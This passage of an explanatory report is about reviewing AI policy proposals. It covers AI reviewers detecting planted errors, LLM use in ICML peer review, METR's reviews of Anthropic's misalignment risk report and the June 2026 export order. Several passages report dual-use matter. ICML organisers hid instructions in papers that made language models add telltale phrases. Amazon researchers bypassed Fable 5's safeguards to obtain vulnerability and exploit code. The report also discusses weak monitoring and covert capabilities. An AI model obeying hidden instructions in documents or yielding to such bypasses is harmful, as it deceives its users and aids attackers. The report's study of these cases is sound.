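| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 | 7.0 / 3.5 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer (astrophysics only) | 9 | 53 | 50 | 51 | 41 | Below 9 |

The remaining two reviewers, small open models specially trained for reviewing, found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

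"An AI checked it" means very little unless the organiser also names the model and the instructions it was given. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini found 12%. Longer instructions more than doubled Claude Code's score on the astrophysics errors, mainly because it started using its tools. With the short request, it read each paper and replied without running any scripts.

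Much of this improvement came from listing what to look for. When Zubeldia and colleagues cut the instructions to 471 words, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors and 76% of the machine-learning errors, within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields. But the shorter list also produced more false alarms, 17% in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning. Skepthical's advantage over a good single model may therefore come more from raising fewer false alarms than from finding more errors. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper.

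Citations were the hardest category for nearly every system. Skepthical did best on them in astrophysics, where it was the only reviewer required to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did. In machine learning, the models spotted many false citations, apparently from memory. This is less likely to work for a new AI policy report, whose sources may include last month's budget request or an obscure regulation, so an organiser should require the system to open every source.

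Even opening the cited source wouldn't catch every bad citation. A model that opened the WWF report cited by the IPCC would have found the year 2035 in it, because the report repeated a mistake from an earlier source.

Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Judges rejected 3% of the leading systems' general complaints, but 30% of their mathematical complaints about clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine-learning papers. Someone who understands the calculation should check such a complaint before it goes to the authors.

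### Whether two models are better than one

The formula for independent reviewers also applies to AI systems, but they may also share blind spots. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much six reviewers or groups of reviewers tended to catch the same astrophysics errors. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where zero means that two reviewers agreed no more often than chance. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions was only about 0.04 for errors in citations and for errors in numbers.

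If two reviewers miss an error with probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the chance that both miss it is

*q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × √(*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)*q*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)).

Skepthical missed 20% of wrong numbers in astrophysics and Claude Code missed 9%, so together they would miss about 2%. Skepthical missed 53% of false citations and Claude Code missed 73%, so together they would still miss about 40%. Adding a second system would therefore catch most of the wrong numbers the first one missed, but people would still have to find many of the false citations.

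These detection rates are far above the *BMJ* reviewers' 29%, but nobody gave people and models the same papers. The errors given to the *BMJ* reviewers were flaws in how researchers had designed and reported a trial, while Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reader can locate in the text. They did not test whether a model notices a missing experiment or an unimportant question. They also limited papers to 20 pages, and many policy reports are much longer.

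The judges were language models too. One of the researchers checked 132 of their decisions, all on a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges had given credit to an AI reviewer when the researcher would not have, so the true rates may be slightly lower. Newer models may well do better than the ones in the table.

### Reviewers who use AI

Even an organiser who wants only human reviewers will probably get some AI help. Kim, Deng and colleagues studied this in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), using ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submitted papers and 17,886 reviewers. One of the conference's two policies banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

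Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved a tenth to the strict one. This made almost no difference, as the conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the strict policy and 26.5% of the others, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer. The senior reviewers who oversaw the process rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length. A second comparison, between reviewers of the same 940 papers, found no difference in review quality.

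The experiment tested rules about using AI, not AI reviewers themselves, and nobody counted the errors each group found, so it doesn't conflict with the planted-error results. Kim and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. GPT-4, a much older model than those in the table, could identify some flaws.

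Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that made a language model add telltale phrases to its output. These instructions caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions, but the survey suggests that most violators went undetected.

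Secret use of AI matters in a policy review mainly because it can make reviewers less independent. If an economist and a lawyer both paste the draft into the same model and adapt its answer, their comments may agree because the model gave them both the same mistake. A ban would be hard to enforce on a dozen experts. The organiser could ask them to write down their own judgement before using a model, and then to state which model they used and for what. The organiser should also follow ICML in allowing only tools that don't train on confidential drafts.

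### Whether the results carry over to policy

All of these planted-error experiments used scientific papers. Nobody seems to have published one that used policy reports, so the share of errors that reviewers or models find in AI policy recommendations is unknown.

Some policy errors closely resemble the planted ones. The mismatched staff figures in the European Commission's assessment of the AI Act are the sort of inconsistency that the better models usually catch. But the text of a draft doesn't show whether an agency will manage to hire inspectors or whether developers will move abroad, so a model would need knowledge of how policies work to help with such claims.

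*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested models on this kind of knowledge, using 40 findings from economics and social science. For example, the models had to identify what happened when day-care centres fined parents for collecting their children late. The fines made more parents late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for the extra time.

GPT-5.2 got 96% of the answers right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 80%, Claude Opus 4.6 75% and the older GPT-4.1 68%. GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time on the surprising findings where it had to predict the direction of an effect, so his conclusion that current models have trouble overcoming their intuitions seems too general.

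Taking the majority answer from ten runs raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models repeated their mistakes. Ten runs of one model should therefore not be counted as ten independent reviewers. Accuracy fell from 81% with a plain question to 57% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, so an organiser should not tell a model what the authors or other reviewers think. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician also lowered accuracy, to 69%, while asking it to reason step by step raised it to 96%.

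Even a perfect score on this test would show only that a model can correctly report what happened after well-studied policies. There are no such studies of a licence for frontier AI training. A model could still help by listing earlier policies that backfired in a similar way, and a specialist could then judge how close the comparison is.

### Predicting what happens to AI policies

For *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. They asked language models to predict whether bills would pass, whom they would affect and who would gain or lose.

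One study tested predictions of whether bills would pass, using 99 bills with known outcomes. Each score is the average of the accuracy on bills that passed and the accuracy on bills that failed. Models given only the text of a bill scored 80%. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill scored 86%, because so few federal bills pass. Giving the models a record of earlier events raised their score to 89%. A more elaborate system reached 96%, but most of the bills dated from before its models were trained, so the training data may have included the outcomes.

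A model that reads only a recommendation is therefore poor at predicting whether Congress will adopt it. Whoever uses the model has to supply the political history and should compare the forecast with a simple base rate. Forecasts from a panel of human experts should have to beat that base rate too.

Le and colleagues found that a small model trained on earlier cases beat much larger models without that training at predicting who would gain or lose from a policy. It scored 0.85 out of 1 for telling benefit from harm, but only 0.62 for identifying which groups the policy would affect. Identifying the groups matters more in a review, because authors who forget a group will not estimate the policy's harm to it. The answers used for scoring came partly from analysts' opinions, so a high score partly reflects agreement with analysts rather than accurate prediction of measured effects.

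They also had models play the affected groups and talk to one another. Separate role-players did worse than one model that considered all the groups together, and several rounds of conversation did not consistently improve the results. In one test, the simulated actors adopted a proposed action 6% of the time when nobody mentioned it, 36% after hearing another actor's full argument for it, and 40% when the prompt listed it as an option. The actors seem to have responded to the suggestion rather than the argument. They ran on DeepSeek-V3, whose training data ends around 2024, so newer models might behave differently, but the result is still a good reason not to replace a table-top exercise with a simulated one.

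### A tool that scores AI governance proposals

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Harvard Kennedy School-led team's tool for scoring proposals on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. A legislator who wants a quick verdict on a bill may be tempted to use it.

The team interviewed 24 experts, whom it found through personal networks and referrals, and collected 91 policies as models. It then wrote 31 descriptions of things a policy might contain, such as testing requirements or protection for whistleblowers. The tool cuts a proposal into overlapping 200-word passages and measures how close each passage is in meaning to each description. The closest passages determine the scores, which the tool combines using weights the team chose. For example, testing counts for 25% of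 the safety score and whistleblower protection for 10%.

The scores show what a proposal emphasises, and Carvão and colleagues say that the scores do not measure whether it would work. The tool also doesn't distinguish between passages that promote, restrict or exempt something. A bill that abolished incident reporting could therefore score about as well on that topic as one that required it.

The subjects also overlap. The 20 policies the team chose as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 on that subject and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues reasonably argue that cybersecurity belongs to both. But a reader who saw only the highest score would often put a safety policy in the wrong category.

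The experts warned that a policy's effects depend on funding and enforcement as well as its text, and one suggested adding enforcement to every subject. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the interviews only weakly support the exact percentages. A respondent to a separate survey wanted to drop national security because of "unacceptable error rates in high-stakes domains".

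The tool could still be useful early in a review. An organiser with a 300-page plan could use it to find the passages on export controls or whistleblowers, then send those passages and the whole draft to the right specialists. It could also help compare hundreds of state bills, though a high safety score would not be evidence that a licence makes anyone safer.

### Dividing the work between people and models

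The planted-error results directly support using models to check citations, numbers and consistency. There is less evidence for using them on the other tasks, where models should supply material for people to judge.

| Task | What models can do | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Open each source and compare it with the claim | Trace important figures to their origin and judge the source's quality |
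| Numbers and consistency | Recalculate figures with code and compare chapters | Check the complaints, especially mathematical ones |
| Effects on behaviour | List similar policies, including those that backfired | Judge whether AI developers would react in the same way |
| Authority and capacity | Find the relevant statutes, budgets and staff numbers | Decide whether the agency could lawfully and practically act |
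| Likelihood of adoption | Collect base rates and the political history | Make the forecast and give reasons |
| Value judgements | Find those that the authors present as facts | Leave the decision to elected officials |

AI models should review the draft before the human reviewers do. The organiser can run two systems from different companies, give both detailed instructions, and require them to open sources and run calculations. A staff member then checks the complaints and passes the sound ones to the authors. This should be manageable, since Skepthical made about seven complaints per clean paper. The human reviewers then receive a draft with fewer wrong numbers and can spend their time on questions about inspectors, courts and foreign developers.

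A cleaner draft does not show that the argument is sound. A model may find nothing wrong with the section on staffing because it had nothing to check the section against. The response log should show which comments came from a model and name the person who checked each one, so that an arbiter knows whom to question.

An organiser can also plant errors in the draft to measure how well this arrangement works. Suppose a colleague adds ten, including a wrong halving time in one chapter and a citation to a statute that doesn't grant the power claimed. If the reviewers find six of the ten, along with 12 genuine errors, they have probably found about 60% of the genuine ones. The draft would then have contained about 20 genuine errors, of which about eight would remain.

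That estimate is rough, and probably too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. The organiser should warn reviewers that the draft contains planted errors, and keep a list so that someone can remove them all before publication.

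## Deciding what the review shows and when to act on it

Once the authors have answered the comments and the arbiter has ruled on the answers, the organiser has to say what the review found. "Experts support the licence" is a poor summary, because reviewers may accept some of its claims and reject others. A more useful report gives each claim one of four verdicts:

- **Supported:** qualified reviewers checked the evidence, and no unanswered objection would change the result.
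- **Refuted:** the evidence shows that the claim is false as written.
- **Untested:** nobody qualified checked the claim, or the evidence cannot settle it.
- **Value judgement:** elected officials must decide.

For the licence in the Gladstone plan, the result might look like this. The dissents are invented.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4 equivalent could do catastrophic harm | Refuted | Years of wide access to such models have not led to a catastrophe | A virologist thinks nobody capable has seriously tried to misuse one |
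| Inspectors can detect a run above the threshold | Untested | No developer has tried to hide a run from them in a trial | An engineer who audits data centres is confident that they would find it |
| Developers without a licence stay well short of GPT-4 | Refuted | Many developers have already passed it | None |
| Congress can create the agency | Supported | Congress has created licensing agencies before | None |
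| The agency can find the staff | Untested | Nobody has estimated how many inspectors it needs | A former regulator expects a backlog of several years |
| Licensing costs less than a limit stated in advance | Untested | The authors stated no limit | None |
| Breakout time stays near 18 months | Refuted | It falls to 9 months in two years even if the computation needed halves only every 24 months | None |
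| 18 months of warning justifies the costs | Value judgement | | |

The three refuted claims are not necessarily fatal, because the authors could repair them with a more capable reference model and scheduled cuts to the threshold. The first and third claims would then be untested, so the reviewers would have to look at them again. Redrafting cannot settle the untested claims about inspectors and staff, which need a trial and a staffing estimate.

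A claim should count as supported only if the organiser can say who checked it and what they looked at. A lack of objections is not enough, because the IPCC's false glacier date drew none in the first round of review.

Dissents should include the reviewer's name, or at least their area of expertise if the reviewer wants to stay anonymous. An economist's doubts about an inspection method matter less than those of the only reviewer who has inspected a data centre.

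### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

Reviewers sometimes think a conclusion is right but the argument for it is weak. METR, which evaluates AI models, took this position in October 2026 on a report by Anthropic. The report made a claim about the safety of Anthropic's own models, but reviewers of policy recommendations will face the same problem.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report bases this conclusion on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The report also claims that Anthropic's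 safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it does know about.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the risk was indeed low, but they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

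In the four categories above, the conclusion and roughly the first claim would be supported, and the claim about unknown misalignment would be untested. The difference matters because the reviewers' main reason for calling the risk low is the model's limited capabilities, and that reason is temporary. It may disappear if Anthropic trains a much more capable model with the same safeguards. A reader told only that "METR agrees that the risk is low" would not know this.

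Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies often have good reasons for withholding evidence, but reviewers should not assume that evidence they haven't seen is reassuring.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication. They also call the review "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal report.

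In November, METR published two more assessments, for which Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

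Outsiders can't check a conclusion that depends on redacted evidence, but METR told them how much was missing. Its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A policy review that uses company secrets, such as how a laboratory schedules its chips, should publish a similar table. The organiser should settle the terms before the review starts and should not give the company a veto.

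Reviewers do not have to agree with the authors before a report comes out. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review and one by METR, and left some disagreements open rather than delay publication to settle them. In a later case, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion, and readers could see both the argument and the objection.

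### Whether to wait for better evidence

Many important claims about AI will still be untested at the end of a review. Researchers disagree about whether governments should then wait.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that understanding of AI's risks is still limited. They want researchers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. A policy aimed at the wrong danger could burden developers without making anyone safer. They propose more research, more transparency from companies and better monitoring of harms. They also want a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular capability, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is might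 still agree on what to do if it happens.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence should inform policy, but argue that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before, so there will be less evidence about a new kind of disaster even if it is more dangerous. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades.

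Casper and colleagues therefore think the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They list fifteen measures that would help, including model registers, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. They argue that these process rules need less evidence to justify them than substantive rules, which limit what developers may build. If a government rejects a reporting duty for lack of evidence, it may lose its best way of getting that evidence.

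The two sides have moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani and another group of colleagues say that policy should help produce evidence faster, such as by protecting outside researchers who test models. The California report also says that evidence can include scientific reasoning about harms not yet observed. For example, it was possible to predict that a nuclear weapon would be destructive before one exploded in a city.

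People still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts developers. The review of the licence gives some support to waiting, since a law based on GPT-4 would now restrict a capability that is already widespread. But nobody knows whether inspectors can find hidden training runs, partly because no law has made developers report their runs. Advocates of waiting should therefore say what evidence would be enough and who will collect it, because otherwise the claim could stay untested indefinitely.

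Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. It is weaker for licensing, which may do harm even as it produces evidence. Reporting duties also have costs, and companies can satisfy them with long documents from which inspectors learn very little.

### When a review is worth the delay

An organiser can compare the value of a review with the cost of waiting for it. The review is worth its delay if

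*p* × *q* × *L* > *D* × *d*.

Here *p* is the chance that the proposal has a serious flaw, *q* is the chance that the reviewers catch it, and *L* is the loss if the government adopts the flawed proposal. *D* is the loss from each month of delay, and *d* is the number of months the review adds. *L* and *D* must be measured in the same units.

Suppose *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0.6, *L* is 100 and *D* is 4. The expected benefit of the review is 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18. A three-month delay subtracts 12, so the review is worthwhile, but a six-month delay subtracts 24, so it isn't. The review breaks even at a delay of four and a half months.

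A longer review may find more, but in this example extending the review from three months to six would not increase the net gain. Even if the six-month review were certain to catch the flaw, its benefit would be 30 and the loss from delay would be 24, leaving a net gain of 6. The three-month review has the same net gain with only a 60% chance of catching the flaw. The detection rates for journal reviewers suggest that even 60% may be optimistic for a small panel.

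Suppose the licence from the break-even calculation costs €500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €1 billion a year. Its net benefit is €500 million a year, so a three-month delay costs €125 million. Under the rule, with the same *p* and *q*, the review is worth the delay if the flaw would cost more than about €694 million, or nearly 17 months of the licence's net benefit. A threshold that inspectors could never enforce might easily cost that much if it stayed in force for several years.

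The rule leaves out false alarms. If reviewers have a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a sound proposal worth 50, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 50 = 3.5. In the first example, this lowers the benefit of the review from 18 to 14.5, which is still just enough to justify the three-month review.

*L* is smaller when officials can quickly repeal a bad measure and undo its effects. It is larger when companies have already spent money to comply, or when a failed law makes legislators unwilling to try again. *D* is hard to estimate for a rare disaster, because most months of delay do no harm and one might do a great deal. An organiser can improve the result most by reducing *d*. If reviewers work on a draft bill while it awaits a committee hearing, the review may add no delay at all.

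### Laws that the EU rushed through

People who want a measure passed quickly can nearly always describe it as urgent, so someone must decide when urgency justifies skipping a review. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three cases in which the European Commission had made that decision for itself.

The first of the three proposals was a set of changes to the rules on companies' responsibility for human rights and environmental harm, part of a package called Omnibus I. The second was a pair of laws against migrant smuggling, and the third relaxed environmental rules for farmers. None of them concerned AI. Civil society groups complained that the Commission had proposed all three without an impact assessment.

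In November 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found shortcomings in how the European Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals that together amounted to maladministration. The Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) says the Commission had interpreted urgency broadly, had not sufficiently justified it to the public and had not documented why it departed from its own rules. For Omnibus I, Commission departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the proposal, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*.

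The farming law shows most clearly what can go wrong, because the Commission published its evidence too late for legislators to use. The Commission proposed the law on 15 March 2024, and the EU adopted it on 13 May. When the Commission skips an impact assessment, it is supposed to publish a document setting out its evidence within three months of the proposal. The complainants pointed out that this document appeared more than nine months after the proposal, when the law had been in place for seven months.

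The Commission replied that its rules on preparing laws are not legally binding and expressly allow exemptions in urgent cases. It said it had gathered the relevant evidence and consulted the people affected. It also gave a reason for each case, saying that companies needed relief before burdensome reporting duties took effect, that the EU's police agency urgently needed more powers against smugglers, and that farmers were protesting across much of Europe.

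The Commission reasonably argues that it needs flexibility, and Anjinho accepted that it must be able to act quickly. But the Commission had also relied on older impact assessments, including for Omnibus I. The complainants replied that if circumstances had changed enough to require amending a law so soon, an assessment from before the change could hardly justify the amendment. Reviewers of urgent AI proposals should likewise check whether the supporting evidence predates the change that prompted the proposal, because a study of AI risks can become outdated within a year.

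In 2026, the Commission agreed to record its exemptions, explain them in public and consult at least some of the people affected. In April it listed its factors for deciding whether a proposal was urgent. These include crises, legal deadlines, the consequences of not acting and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The complainants objected that almost anything could meet that last description. They also noted that the Commissioner who grants exemptions might be in charge of the proposal that needs one.

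The Ombudsman, who can criticise the Commission but cannot cancel a law, closed the cases on 23 June 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) welcomes the Commission's generally constructive reply but finds that the reply does not yet make clear what steps the Commission will take. Anjinho decided that further inquiries were not justified for now and will return to the matter when the Commission has finished revising its rules.

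The Commission also proposed amending the AI Act without a new impact assessment, although the Ombudsman's inquiry did not cover that proposal. On 19 November 2025, six days before her finding, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because technical standards for meeting them were late. A staff working document published with the proposal gave the reasons for the changes and the expected savings for companies.

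This was better than the farming case, since legislators had the document from the start. But the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had no impact assessment to review. A full assessment could have compared a general postponement with narrower options, such as delaying only the requirements that lacked standards. It could also have estimated the effect on people assessed with high-risk systems during the delay, such as job applicants, and weighed that against the savings for companies.

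### The order that disabled two models

An American order in June 2026 took effect much faster than any of these laws. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software.

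Anthropic released the models on 9 June and received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

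Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

The order depended on claims that a reviewer could have checked separately:

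| Claim behind the order | Verdict on the public evidence |
|---|---|
| The bypass gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere | Refuted, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Excluding foreign nationals would prevent the harm | Untested, and an American attacker could have used the same bypass |
| Anthropic could exclude foreign nationals without cutting off everyone else | Refuted when Anthropic had to disable both models |
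| The added security was worth the disruption | Value judgement |

On the first claim, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government or a rival company could repeat the test.

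There is a reasonable case for the government's decision to act first. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. If the bypass had unlocked those abilities for anyone with a Fable 5 account, serious attacks might have occurred during a month of review. The order was also reversible, and the government did later reverse it.

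But the most important check would have taken very little time. On the day it received the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that other public models could do what the report described. In terms of the delay rule, *D* may have been enormous, but *d* could have been a day or less. Reviewers would probably also have learned from a phone call to an Anthropic engineer that the company could not separate foreign users from Americans.

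The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, based the decision to lift them on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. His wording suggests that the department thought the risk had fallen, whereas Anthropic maintained that the bypass had never exposed anything unusual.

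The episode led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. However, it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic says the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, so governments had no standard for when to act. It is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores four things: how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first. Companies should not set this standard alone, since a lenient one would protect their products. But any agreed standard would have given officials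 criteria for assessing the bypass before they sent the letter.

Anthropic says it supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models if Congress sets out a process "grounded in technical facts". Such a law could let officials impose a short emergency order at once and require an independent check of the main claims within a few days.

### Stages, expiry dates and triggers

A government doesn't have to choose between adopting a whole proposal and waiting for perfect evidence. It can begin with the parts that reviewers support and use them to test the rest. For the licence, that might take three stages:

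| Stage | What the law requires | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers and cloud companies report large training runs | The reports roughly match independent estimates of chip use |
| Trial inspections | Inspectors look for runs that cooperating developers have hidden | Inspectors find at least nine of ten |
| Licensing | Developers need permission for the largest runs | |

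The condition for licensing is a fairly demanding test. Inspectors who can find only 60% of hidden runs would have about a 5% chance of finding nine or more out of ten. But cooperating developers may hide their runs less cleverly than a developer who wants to break the law, so a reviewer should help design the trial.

Introducing the law in stages suits both sides of the dispute about evidence, because the first stage mostly produces information and the last restricts developers. The main risk is that a dangerous capability emerges while the law is still in its first stage. Developers may also hurry to finish large runs before licensing begins.

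Legislators also have to decide what happens if the evidence from a stage is unclear. Licensing could start automatically unless the agency finds that the inspections failed, which leaves opponents to show that the law won't work, or it could start only after another vote, which leaves supporters to show that it will. This choice may matter more than the exact pass mark, and it is partly a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

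An expiry date ends a measure unless somebody renews it. It is especially useful for emergency orders, which officials issue before anyone has checked the evidence. If the June order had been set to expire after seven days, the Commerce Department would have needed to justify each further week. For a permanent licensing agency, an expiry date could do more harm than good, because companies might delay compliance in the hope that the law lapses. The law could instead keep the agency in place and set an expiry date only for the numerical threshold. If the agency failed to update the threshold in time, a stricter fallback could apply until it did.

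A trigger starts a new review when a specific event happens. The law should say what the event is, who decides that it has happened and how soon the review must begin. METR's finding that Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold shows why it matters who decides, since Anthropic and an outside evaluator with access to its data could reach different views about the same models. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. There can be good reasons for such a change, but a developer should not be able to change a trigger that is meant to constrain it.

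When a trigger occurs, reviewers may need to recheck only part of the proposal. If someone releases an open-weight model that matches the reference model, reviewers should recheck whether the licence still changes anyone's behaviour, but they need not re-examine Congress's legal authority. If algorithms improve faster than expected, reviewers should recalculate the breakout time and ask the agency whether it has enough staff for the additional companies that a lower threshold would cover. The organiser can use the table of verdicts to see which reviewers to call back.
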